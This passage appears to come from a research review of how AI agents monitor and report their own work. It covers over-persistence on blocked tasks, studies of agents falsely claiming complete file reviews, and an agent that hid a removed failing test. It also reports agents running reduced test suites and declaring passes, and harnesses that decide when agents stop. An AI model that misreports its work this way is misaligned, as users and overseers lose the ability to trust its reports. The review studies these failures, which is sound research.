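| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 weeks | −0.13 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 weeks | −0.23 | 26% |

All four models named most of the problems quickly, but two did worse than the policy that ignored the signs. These two ran out of stock no more often than the better models, and their records suggest that they scored low because they spent too much on protection. During a two-week canal closure, DeepSeek ordered 80 units when weekly demand was about 20 and 117 were already on the way. Sonnet made the opposite mistake in another episode. It knew that the port was congested but stopped ordering by sea because it had 104 units in transit.

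All four models ran short more often in weeks when they diagnosed the problem correctly than in weeks when they missed it, probably because severe problems are easier to notice and harder to withstand. The shortage rate therefore does not measure how often an agent ignored its own diagnosis.

Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models' failures lie mainly in control. The evidence for this is weaker than the detection rates suggest, because the score doesn't penalize false alarms. A model that named all six possible problems every week would detect every problem without delay. Naming a problem also doesn't require judging how long it will last or how much stock it will hold up. Sonnet's mistake with the 104 units came partly from misjudging its supply. The reference policy also knew the exact probabilities behind the simulated changes, while the models had only a description in words. The experiment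 shows that recognizing a problem isn't enough for a good response, but some of the shortfall may still come from poor monitoring.

### Judging which tools a task needs

Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) directly compared models' judgments with their actions in *From Knowing to Acting*, although on solvable tasks. In one condition, 18 models stated which tools each of 1,076 tasks required, without doing the task. In the other, they did the tasks and chose tools freely. For example, a model asked for the capital of France and today's weather there should need a tool only for the weather.

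Reasoning often improved the judgments more than the actions. On tasks that required no tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged correctly but acted wrongly 23% of the time without extended reasoning and 42% of the time with it. GPT-5 showed the same mismatch on 74% of the tasks that needed tools for only some parts. For Qwen3.5, however, reasoning barely changed these rates.

This looks like a control gap, but an unnecessary tool call may be a sensible check. On the tasks that needed no tools, Sonnet with extended reasoning answered correctly 96% of the time, so the extra calls rarely prevented success. The models also judged and acted in separate runs. A model that says in one run that it needs no calculator may judge differently when it has the calculator and a problem to solve. Repeating the comparison on blocked tasks, where continuing cannot help, would be a stronger test.

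### Whether training for completion causes over-persistence

Chen, Zhao and colleagues attribute over-persistence to training that rewards agents for finishing tasks. A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose training gives 1 point for a patch that passes the tests and h points for an honest handoff, and deducts k points for further work. If p is the probability that further work will succeed, continuing is better when

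p − k > h

If training rewards only passing patches, a handoff earns nothing and more work brings no deduction, so continuing is worthwhile however small the chance of success. If a passing patch earns 1 point, a handoff earns 0.3, and more work brings a deduction of 0.1, continuing is worthwhile only when the chance is above 40%. An agent trained under the first rule might keep going even when it correctly judges success unlikely, which would be a control gap once people use it for work where wasted effort matters.

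Training could also cause a monitoring gap. An agent that has practiced only on solvable tasks may learn to expect a way past every error, and so misjudge a real barrier. Rewarding handoffs would address the first possibility, but closing a monitoring gap requires training on blocked tasks, from which the agent can learn to recognize a barrier.

The results from ImpasseBench fit this explanation only partly. The help tool and its instruction sharply reduced over-persistence, possibly because they overrode a habit from training. But agents may also have continued because they had no information that the operator would accept an unfinished task. Over-persistence also varied greatly between models. Haiku used up its steps in 90% of runs with persistent barriers, while the two GPT-5.6 models, which solved more of the ordinary tasks, never did. The Qwen models solved the fewest ordinary tasks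 and also almost never used up their steps, so general coding ability doesn't explain the pattern. Differences in training might, but the study did not examine how each company trained its models.

Training a model to finish tasks might teach it to keep trying, but it might also teach it to call the completion tool early. Qwen3-Coder 30B usually ended blocked runs by calling that tool and reporting that it had not verified its work. The explanation therefore needs to specify which training conditions lead to persistence and which to early completion.

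Liu and colleagues found that models that get better at doing tasks do not reliably get better at abstaining. The newer Claude and Gemini models they tested abstained correctly more often than the older ones, by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively. Newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting but worse at abstaining. The Claude and Gemini results suggest that more training for completion does not always weaken restraint, though their developers may also have trained them to abstain. The Gemini comparison also mixes the effect of a newer version with that of a larger model, because it compares a Flash model with a later Pro model.

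None of these comparisons isolates the effect of training. The earlier experiments that penalized wrong answers showed that rewards can change how readily a model abstains from a question, but a long task also requires the agent to recognize when its situation has changed. A direct test would train copies of one model on the same repair tasks, rewarding some only for passing patches and others for justified handoffs as well. Varying whether the training set includes blocked tasks would help separate the effect of the rewards from the effect of exposure to such tasks. The training explanation would have much stronger support if the copies rewarded only for passing patches made more calls after seeing sufficient evidence that an unfamiliar barrier blocked the task, but handled temporary faults no better than the other copies.

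## Agents' final reports compared with records of their work

Auditors can compare an agent's final report with its trajectory, the record of its actions, to check claims such as having read every file. The completion studies instead compared the report with the state of the environment. Comparing it with the trajectory can reveal a false account of the work even when the work turned out well.

### File reviews that agents left incomplete

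*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduced OverclaimBench, a set of five long but feasible review tasks. The three code tasks are a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a review of an infrastructure configuration (100 files) and a decision on whether to release a payments service (221 files). The other two are vetting 240 mathematical proofs and planning a software team's next few weeks of work from 519 documents. In each task, the agent writes a one-page brief and states how it scoped its review. The agent can read all the files, which fit within the context window of every proprietary model in the study.

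Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. A program searched the tool results for text from each file and counted a file as touched if at least one line unique to it reached the agent or a subagent (a second agent given part of the work). A separate model then compared the agent's report with the list of untouched files.

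Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). They admitted the gap in 152 of these runs, did not mention it in 213 and falsely claimed a complete review in 409. Smyth and colleagues call the last two groups, which make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs, misleading. The table shows the eight proprietary models, each with 100 runs except Gemini, which had 40.

| Model | Incomplete runs | Admitted the gap | Left it unmentioned | Claimed a complete review | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
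|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96% |

In one extreme case, Sonnet 5 opened only one proof but reported that it had read all 240 in full. Opus 5's reports were sometimes just as wrong, but others were among the most candid. In one proof review, it said it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and called the unread ones "the main gap in what I'm telling you."

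Explicit false claims, which appeared in 52.8% of incomplete runs, are stronger evidence of misleading reports than unmentioned gaps are, because whether an omission misleads depends on what the reader infers. For example, GPT-5.6 Terra truthfully reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but it had never opened 85 of them. The study is lenient about runs in which the agent touched every file. It could not count any of them as misleading, even if the agent claimed to have read everything in full, although in 17.8% of them the agent read less than half of the lines.

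In another 1,200 runs with six models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents. Requiring subagents cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, but raised the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports from 80.7% to 93.8%. Misleading reports still fell from 276 to 183 because agents left fewer reviews incomplete.

### Why the test needs no assumption about intent

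Smyth and colleagues define overclaiming as asserting an action or level of completion that evidence in the agent's context contradicts. An auditor can apply this definition using only the agent's message and the tool results, without knowing whether the agent's review reached the right conclusions. If no text from a file reached the agent, its statement that it read the file is false, whether it was lying, had miscounted or was repeating a stock phrase.

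Under this definition, the agent also had the relevant evidence in its context, because it was describing its own reading. An agent whose code fails a hidden test, by contrast, may have had no way to find out. The agent may still not have noticed the contradiction, since an agent that has opened 175 of 221 files must compare two long lists to find out which ones it missed. The study therefore establishes that agents misreported their reading, but not whether they also failed to monitor it.

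### False claims and missed defects

The researchers planted one to four serious defects in each set of files, such as a fraud alarm that was configured but switched off. They then checked whether each report identified the defects.

| Type of run | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 32.4% |
| Left the gap unmentioned | 42.0% |
| Claimed a complete review | 58.2% |
| Admitted the gap | 76.8% |

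Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that had touched every file. The main cause was incomplete reading rather than the false claim, since agents reported 83.2% of the defects when all the evidence had reached them and 1.8% when it hadn't. But the false claim removes the warning that would lead a user to check what the agent didn't read.

Agents that admitted the gap missed even more defects, partly because admissions were relatively common in the proof review, where the defects were harder to find. Admitting the gap is therefore not a sign of better work, but users of these agents at least knew that some of the material was unread.

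An agent's report that it has finished is weak evidence of success in longer coding projects too. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tested agents that had to keep building on their own code. The agents said they had finished, without naming any shortcoming, in 73% of the steps that passed and 52% of those that failed. If half of all steps passed, only 58% of the steps with such a report would have passed.

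### Reports from real coding sessions

Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, searched for misleading reports in 8,600 real sessions for Transluce, a research organization that builds tools for analyzing agents. Some sessions came from Transluce's own work and the rest from the public collection introduced in *SWE-chat* (2026), which records developers using agents in their own projects. Zhang used a model judge to detect overselling, which includes declaring unfinished tasks done, overstating certainty and concealing errors. The judge marked a case as severe if the behavior was blatant and persistent, if the transcript contained evidence of malicious intent, or if the agent's actions had significant consequences, such as sending unreviewed code to production.

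The judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions but 0.1% of 3,627 Transluce sessions. The published summary of "around 2%" therefore describes the public SWE-chat collection, and the combined rate is about 1%. Different models handled different, non-random parts of the data, so Zhang cautions against using the results to compare models.

A broader definition of unfaithful reporting gives a much higher rate. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, annotated 435 reports from randomly chosen SWE-chat sessions and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37%). They counted both claims that the records contradict and claims that go beyond what the records establish, so a true claim could count as unfaithful if the agent had no evidence for it.

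Of 339 claims that users challenged and agents then admitted were wrong or unsupported, about 69% overstated the success of the task. Dealing with such a problem took users 4.3 more turns on average and nearly 13 minutes of the agent's recorded working time.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured how much of an agent's work its final report covers. They analyzed 5,851 SWE-chat sessions containing 355,942 tool calls. Reports referred to about one action in eleven, and a model that read only the report could recover roughly a fifth of the action log. Both figures were about the same whether or not the session later needed human correction, so low coverage did not help identify the sessions that would need it.

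These omissions are not necessarily misleading. The researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so a truthful report that made five claims about a run of 55 tool calls would also mention one action in eleven. A developer rarely needs to know about every file the agent opened.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that the further an agent's actions departed from its original plan, the more its report resembled that plan. The agent may be describing what it meant to do, but part of the trend could come from the measure, which is the report's overlap with the plan minus its overlap with the action log. This score can be above zero only if the agent departed from the plan, because otherwise the log contains every planned step in order.

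### A validation check that failed

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had also intended to estimate how often reports contain unsupported claims. When fixed rules could not match a claim to the log, a language model decided whether the log supported it. To test this step, the researchers coded 99 of the model's decisions by hand.

| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Human: supported | 29 | 7 |
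| Human: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The model and the human coding agreed on 55 of the 99 claims, and they would have agreed on about 45 by chance. The human coding rejected 37 of the 66 claims that the model accepted. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusion about the rate of false claims. The hand-coded figures can't replace the model's estimate, because the researchers chose the claims to cover the model's different verdicts, not to represent all claims.

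Other audits that rely on model judges could have the same weakness. OverclaimBench reduces the risk by using a program to determine which files the agent touched, so its judge only has to interpret the report. When Smyth and colleagues repeated each judgment eight times, all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of the incomplete runs, though a judge could make the same mistake each time.

### Why the rates differ

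The studies' headline figures range from 0.1% to 80.4%, but they measure different things.

| Reports examined | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete OverclaimBench runs | False claim or unmentioned gap | 80.4% |
| All OverclaimBench runs | False claim or unmentioned gap | 54.6% |
| All OverclaimBench runs | False claim of a complete review | 35.9% |
| SWE-chat work reports | Any false or unsupported claim | 37.2% |
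| SWE-chat sessions | Severe overselling | 1.8% |
| Transluce's own sessions | Severe overselling | 0.1% |

Changing the denominator alone lowers OverclaimBench's figure from 80.4% to 54.6%. The choice could matter far more in ordinary use, where agents finish more of their tasks. If agents left 5% of real tasks incomplete and gave misleading reports on 80% of those, only 4% of all sessions would contain such a report, even though agents would be misreporting unfinished work about as often as they did in the file reviews. A model rated 87.5% of SWE-chat sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success, which suggests that in many of them the agent had little unfinished work to misreport.

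Much of the twentyfold difference between the two SWE-chat results comes from how severe a problem had to be to count. Yang and colleagues counted any report with at least one unsupported statement, whereas Zhang designed the judge especially to avoid false positives among severe cases. The studies also used different samples and methods of judging, so the difference doesn't mean that either is wrong.

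OverclaimBench's tasks are unusually demanding. Smyth and colleagues used large collections of files and scattered the evidence across them, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce overclaiming. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave agents small code repositories in which they could take a shortcut that looked like a finished job. In 12 runs, most of the 14 combinations of model and harness never took the shortcut while reporting the job as done. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes frequent overselling, but it also notes that its author gives agents unusually hard tasks that are difficult to check. How often users encounter overclaiming may therefore depend on how long and tedious the work is.

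### Whether agents lose track or withhold what they know

A false report could come from an agent that has lost track of its work or from one that registers a problem and doesn't mention it. The second is closer to what people usually mean by dishonesty. Training that rewarded confident summaries could have produced either, so it explains how the behavior arose but doesn't show whether the agent had registered a problem when it wrote the report.

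Several results suggest that agents misjudge their own work. In *FeatureArc* (2026), which had agents develop software in stages, they rarely noticed their earlier errors. When their final tests failed, they usually dismissed the failure without checking whether it predated their changes. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where agents built other agents, six of the reports on the new agents contradicted the record. In four of these, the builder vouched for code that had never run in its final form. An agent that tests its code, changes it again and then reports that it works may simply have failed to update its assessment.

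Smyth and colleagues saw a similar failure when they gave a model a single defective proof to check. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form, apparently without detecting the change, and then approved the proof. In these runs it also stated that every step had a justification, although the faulty one had none. The model may have recognized a familiar argument and reported on that instead of the proof it was given.

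Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. This makes losing track a less convincing explanation for the false claims about reading, because agents that were only losing track should make them more often after missing three files than after missing two hundred.

Agents can also recall much more than they report. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paused agents at several points in 37 software repair tasks and questioned separate copies of them about their work. The copies answered 93.6% of the questions correctly, while a model that had read only the agents' reports answered 52.0% correctly. In one task, the agent had found that its change could cause a server error for some users after a password change, but its progress reports did not convey this.

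These results make it unlikely that the information was lost, but they don't show that agents chose to withhold it. A question about a particular risk reminds the agent of it, but when writing a report, the agent has to decide without prompting that the risk is worth mentioning. A short report also has to leave out a lot, even if its author is honest. When Xu and colleagues had the reports rewritten at the same length with access to the full record, readers recovered only about eight percentage points more.

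The clearest evidence of withholding comes from agents' reasoning text. Zhang describes a session in which an agent had to convert a set of tests to a new format. The agent wrote in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, but that "most of the core functionality remains intact." In its summary, it then listed the tests as converted and didn't mention the removal. The agent clearly knew it had removed the test, though it may have considered this too minor to report.

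*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) gives two examples of misleading reports. One agent recognized that its own change had caused a test to fail, then ran a shorter set of tests that skipped the failing one and declared that the tests had passed, without disclosing the failure. Another agent found that its tests passed only when the program loaded an old installed copy of the software instead of the modified code, but it concluded that "we're good" and reported that all tests passed. That agent may have convinced itself that the result was acceptable, which would be a failure of judgment as well as of reporting. *Multi-step SWE* describes the same ambiguity in many of its failed runs, where agents had evidence of a defect but explained it away or stopped anyway.

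Training is a plausible underlying cause of misleading reports, but the evidence is mostly indirect. A grader that sees only the final message may score a confident summary higher than one that admits a gap, so training would penalize disclosure. Smyth and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that an earlier model, o3, made false claims about its actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by rewarding honest admissions of failure on impossible tasks, but the GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs. The change may still have helped, since no earlier OpenAI model was tested for comparison. Smyth and colleagues also suggest that training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did what they reported. Training would then never have distinguished doing the work from claiming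 to have done it, and the difference would appear only later, on tasks tedious enough to tempt agents to skip work.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

If an agent acknowledges a gap in its work while reasoning and then denies it in the message that follows, the reasoning is strong evidence that the agent registered the gap. The absence of such reasoning is weak evidence of anything, because records often contain little reasoning at all. Only 11.5% of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analyzed included any separate reasoning text, and its median length was 40 characters.

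An admission after a user complains doesn't show what the agent knew earlier. In a case from Yang and colleagues, an agent reported that it had fixed missing database tables, but the user restarted the server and saw the same errors. The agent then reexamined its code and found that the code was discarding every database command. It admitted the mistake, which it had apparently discovered only after the user complained.

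Researchers could copy an OverclaimBench run just before the agent writes its report and ask the copy which files it has not opened. If the copy names them correctly and the original still claims a complete review, the agent had the correct information and misreported it. If the copy also reports a complete review, the agent more likely lost track of what it had opened. The question should cover all the files, because asking about only an unopened one would hint that the agent had skipped it.

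The direction of errors would also help distinguish agents that lose track of their work from agents that have learned to look successful. Agents that lose track should sometimes report that they missed something when they had read everything, while agents that have learned to look successful should rarely do so. OverclaimBench can't test this because it puts every run that touched all the files into one category, regardless of what the agent reported.

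Another experiment could have the harness show the agent a list of the files it has not opened before it writes the report. If an agent still claimed a complete review, forgetting which files it had opened could not be the reason. More accurate reports would be harder to interpret, since the list would correct the agent's memory but might also suggest that someone was checking. To separate these effects, researchers could give some agents only a notice that someone will compare the report with the trajectory. If the notice worked as well as the list, agents could tell without the list that their review was incomplete, though the notice might have prompted them to check.

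Researchers could test the role of training by training copies of one model on the same long reviews. Graders would see only the final message for some copies, and the trajectory as well for others. If the copies graded on the message alone made more false claims, this would show that such grading can cause overclaiming. Researchers could then question those copies before they report, to learn whether training had impaired their knowledge of their own work or only their willingness to disclose it.

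## Experiments that supply a stopping rule from outside

If a model's confidence contains information that the model doesn't use, a harness that acts on that confidence should get better results from the same model. Several teams have built such harnesses. Others have trained models to state their confidence more accurately, or have used a check outside the model to decide when to stop.

### A fitted rule for retrying

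In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao and colleagues asked nine models to rate their chance of success on 100 text, code and image problems. Each model gave one rating before solving a problem, under instructions not to calculate anything, and another after answering. Most models were more accurate on the problems they rated highly.

The researchers then compared how long each model reasoned when its confidence ratings were high and when they were low, and found no common pattern. Anthropic's models often reasoned less when their ratings were high, as a model that used its ratings sensibly might, while several open-weight models reasoned more. The claim in the title therefore fits some models better than others. Length is also an ambiguous measure of control, because the second rating comes after the reasoning and so can't have determined how long the model reasoned. A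 hard problem may also need a long solution even when the model is confident.

Cao and colleagues next trained a classifier to decide, from the two ratings, whether to trust an answer or try again. They used a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between two groups of points, and fitted it separately to each model's results on the 100 problems because models use the rating scale differently. GPT-OSS's second rating, for example, had an AUROC of 0.87 but an ECE of 0.41, so it ranked answers well but was very inaccurate as a probability. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only model whose ratings passed all the team's tests of discrimination and calibration. The main experiment used only Sonnet, so it shows what the method can do in a favorable case.

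One test problem shows how the loop works. A diagram contained twenty identical resistors, each with resistance R, and the task was to find the resistance between points A and B. Sonnet rated its chance of solving the problem at 0.45. It read the diagram as a four-by-two grid of diamond-shaped cells, calculated 4R and rated this answer at 0.72. The rule rejected the answer, so the harness requested another attempt. It showed Sonnet the first answer, the rating and Sonnet's reason for the rating, and told it to try a different method. It left out the earlier reasoning, which might have led Sonnet to repeat its mistake. This time Sonnet read the grid as three by two, used the circuit's symmetry and calculated 2R, which was correct. Its rating rose sharply, and the rule ended the loop.

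The harness allows up to four attempts. If there is more than one, a separate judge sees them in random order, without the ratings, and selects one of the existing answers. In another example, Sonnet had to name the modern Vietnamese province where a Ming general suffered his first major defeat. It named a different province in each of four attempts, and the judge picked the right one. The low ratings had led the harness to keep trying but did not show which answer was correct.

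### How much of the gain comes from confidence

The researchers tested the harness on 1,859 questions from three benchmarks and compared it with other ways of using extra computation. In Self-Refine, the model criticizes its first solution, then revises it or solves the problem again if the answer may be wrong. The plain aggregator always makes four independent attempts and has a model choose the final answer.

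| Method | Accuracy | Attempts per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 48.3% | 1.0 | $0.29 |
| Self-Refine | 52.4% | 1.5 | $0.45 |
| Plain aggregator | 53.7% | 4.0 | $1.42 |
| Harness with fitted rule | 56.9% | 2.4 | $0.78 |

The aggregator ignores confidence but achieves more than half of the harness's gain. The harness scores 3.2 points higher than the aggregator at a little over half the cost. Its lead is 4.6 points on visual problems, 3.0 on expert-level science questions and 0.9 on programming.

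Confidence may not account for all of this lead, because later attempts in the harness also benefit from access to the earlier answers. A smaller test on 100 questions isolates the rule better by comparing it with random retries that average the same number of attempts. Random retrying scored 45.7%, compared with 47.0% for the fitted rule and 44.0% for a single attempt. With so few questions, the 1.3-point difference between the fitted rule and random retrying could easily be due to chance.

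The same test gives better evidence that the ratings help decide when to stop. When the fitted rule stopped after one attempt, the answer was right 77% of the time, compared with 43% when the harness stopped at random. The ratings can therefore save attempts on problems the model has already solved, even if their effect on accuracy is uncertain.

Sonnet's confidence ratings helped identify which problems needed more work, but not which attempt at a problem to trust. In the full experiment, accuracy rose from 16% to 42% on problems where Sonnet rated its first answer low, but fell from 67% to 64% where the rating was high. Ratings varied much less between attempts at the same problem than between problems. In the smaller test, choosing the highest-rated of four attempts gave 44.0% accuracy, no better than a single attempt.

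### Whether a model with no retry option has a control gap

With a single attempt, Sonnet could not rate its answer and then start again. A control gap exists only if the agent could have acted on its judgment. The harness's gain shows that the ratings help a system that can retry, but not that Sonnet would have ignored them had it been able to retry. The same issue arises in ImpasseBench, where agents without the help-request tool had no direct way to hand over a blocked task.

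Self-Refine comes closer to testing for a control gap because the model helps decide whether to try again. Sonnet averaged 1.5 attempts under Self-Refine and 2.4 under the fitted rule, so Sonnet may have accepted answers the rule would have rejected. But under Self-Refine the model also sees its full earlier reasoning, which can make a wrong answer look convincing.

A better experiment would show the model its own rating of an answer and let it choose whether to try again for a stated deduction in points. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, each retry loses 0.1 points, and retrying answers with a certain rating has raised accuracy from 20% to 40% in the past. Retrying these answers would then add a net 0.1 points on average. A model given these figures that still kept such answers would have a control gap.

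### Acting on confidence during a run

Cao and colleagues did not test long agent tasks. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) used stated confidence to control agents in simulated household tasks and online shopping. At each step, the agent outputs a proposed action, a confidence score and an explanation of any doubts. The harness keeps the score and explanation in the agent's history. If the score is below a threshold, usually set at 0.8 or higher, the harness holds back the action and prompts the agent for three new proposals that address the doubts.

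The harness chooses among the proposals by adding up the confidence behind each distinct action and dividing by three. Suppose two proposals are to open a drawer, with confidence 0.9 and 0.7, and the third is to open the fridge, with confidence 0.95. The drawer scores 0.53 and the fridge 0.32, so the drawer ranks first. Because 0.53 is still below the threshold, the harness gives the agent any earlier history it had left out and repeats the process.

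The table shows success rates for both kinds of task, with the ECE of the agent's final confidence on the household tasks.

| Harness | Household success | Shopping success | Household ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 63.6% | 29.3% | 0.31 |
| Reflection without a confidence trigger | 66.4% | 33.4% | 0.26 |
| Confidence kept in history | 65.7% | 31.4% | 0.11 |
| Reflection when confidence is low | 72.9% | 38.6% | 0.21 |
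| Both confidence methods | 74.3% | 42.9% | 0.17 |

When the history included the agent's confidence, calibration improved greatly but success rose by only about two points. Triggering reflection when confidence was low raised success much more, although calibration was worse. This suggests that better monitoring helps little unless something acts on it. However, part of the gain comes from the extra proposals, since a method that only sampled several proposals and looked for agreement reached 69.5% on household tasks and 37.1% on shopping.

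Reflection also caused some runs to fail that would otherwise have succeeded. On the household tasks, the combined harness turned failure into success in 14.3% of tasks and success into failure in 3.6%. These figures match the overall rise from 63.6% to 74.3% only as shares of all tasks, although Zhang, Choubey and colleagues describe them as shares of the original failures and successes. Reflection often raised confidence more in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded. Successful runs usually started with high confidence, which left less room for an increase, but the researchers also found cases where reflection raised confidence in a bad plan.

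A confidence trigger may work less well on longer tasks. The agents that Li and colleagues studied were still far too confident halfway through long research runs, so a rule that intervened only when confidence was low would probably miss many failing runs at that point. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey of work on model uncertainty, warns that control can amplify errors in confidence, for example by making an agent use tools too much or too little.

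### Training for calibrated confidence

Another approach is to improve the confidence itself. Training for reasoning usually rewards a model with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q with each answer and subtracted the Brier penalty, the squared difference between q and the outcome. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is

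p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when the stated confidence equals the true probability. The expected reward is then p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.36 if the stated confidence is 0.6 and 0.20 if it is 1. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence receives no reward, although it would receive the highest possible score if the reward measured only calibration.

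Some scoring rules don't give this protection. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so a deliberately wrong answer would score higher. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that two rewards that models could game usually lowered accuracy. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on combining a correctness reward with a Brier penalty.

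Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Their method produced an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary training, with similar accuracy (62.1% versus 63.0%). On six other sets of questions, ECE averaged 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.40 before training. The improvement therefore carried over to new questions, but the model remained noticeably miscalibrated on them.

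This training improves monitoring but doesn't teach the model what to do with its confidence. Damani and colleagues decided that themselves, having the model answer each question several times and weighting each answer by the model's confidence in it. This gave better results than an ordinary majority vote.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* trains agents in a similar way, comparing the confidence they state at each step with the final outcome of the run. On household tasks, this lowered ECE from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing success. AUROC over the first three steps rose by 0.05 to 0.10, depending on the reward. From the first step, the trained agent's confidence predicted which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much less accurate at identifying which attempt at a given task was failing. Sonnet's ratings had the same weakness. Such confidence could help a harness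 decide which tasks to give to a person, but would be less useful for deciding when to abandon an attempt.

### Training the decision to abstain

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, directly trained a model's control over whether to answer. The prompt gives a target accuracy t, and the model either answers or abstains. The reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining, and −t ÷ (1 − t) for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the probability of being right is above t.

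Earlier training with these rewards had left models insensitive to the target, which He and colleagues attribute largely to dividing by the standard deviation. The usual method has the model answer each question several times, subtracts the average reward from each reward, and then divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose half the answers are right and none are abstentions. At a target of 0.5, the rewards are 1 and −1. At 0.9, they are 1 and −9. After the division, both pairs become 1 and −1, so the larger penalty has no effect. Without the division, a wrong answer counts as −1 at the lower target and −5 at the higher one. They removed the division and gradually scaled down the rewards at high targets to keep training stable.

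As the accuracy target rose from 10% to 90%, a trained model with 4 billion parameters increased its abstention rate from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Even after being trained to respond to the target, the model missed the 90% target on average, perhaps because it overestimated how likely some of its answers were to be correct.

### Requiring evidence before an agent stops

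A harness can also avoid relying on the agent's confidence. *When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) requires the agent to submit a certificate before declaring a task complete. The certificate links each part of the answer to recorded tool results and shows how the agent calculated any derived value.

Suppose the task is to report how much a shop's sales rose from February to March. The agent must give the difference, cite a successful lookup for each month, and state that it subtracted one result from the other. A program checks that the cited results exist, are for the right shop and months, and give the same difference when subtracted. If any check fails, the program sends the agent the reason and an instruction to continue.

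Liu tested this method, called evidence-carrying termination, on synthetic data tasks. Some runs began with all the evidence the answer needed. In the rest, some of it was missing or faulty but still obtainable. The table compares the method with a controller reproduced from existing agent software and with a language model that read the full record. A supported completion is one in which the recorded evidence supports every part of the answer.

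| What decides whether to stop | Stopped too early | Continued needlessly | Supported completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing controller | 40 of 66 | 0 of 66 | 92 of 132 |
| Language model reading the record | 18 of 66 | 21 of 66 | 64 of 132 |
| Evidence check | 0 of 66 | 0 of 66 | 97 of 132 |

The zero in the first column is unsurprising, because a premature stop is by definition a completion without the support that the program checks for. The check also caused no needless continuation in the 66 runs that already had enough evidence, which is more informative. Compared with the existing controller, it added a modest average of 0.9 turns, 4,653 tokens and about a quarter of a cent per run.

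The tasks favored this method because the planted faults largely matched what the program was designed to detect, and because someone had already specified exactly what each answer needed. Writing such a specification is practical for a sales figure but harder for an open-ended software repair. The program also checks only whether the record supports the answer, so it would accept an answer based on a false entry in the shop's database. Of the 132 runs, 35 never reached a supported completion, since the program can block a bad answer without helping the agent find a good one.

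### When the record doesn't contain the result

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, studied an agent that could not see whether its work had succeeded. The agent edited a website to increase sign-ups by simulated users. Sign-ups depended on four features of the site, such as its size and the number of sign-up steps, but the agent didn't know the formula and could not access the simulator.

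Each run had six cycles, in which the agent proposed a change and a gate accepted or rejected it. The first gate relied on the agent's own claim. The second used a stronger model that read the files, the change and its own past verdicts, and was told to reject changes without evidence. The third accepted a change only if the simulator recorded more sign-ups. Park and Choi ran the experiment three times with each gate, starting from an average of 33 sign-ups.

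| Gate | Accepted when there was no gain | Rejected when there was a gain | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's claim | 100% | 0% | 77 |
| Stronger judge | 40% | 37.5% | 87 |
| Simulator | 0% | 0% | 113 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of the cycles produced none. In one run, it simplified the sign-up process and rewrote the landing page, which raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. It then added testimonials and other standard marketing features, and sign-ups fell to 91. The agent described each of these changes as an improvement, and the gate kept them all.

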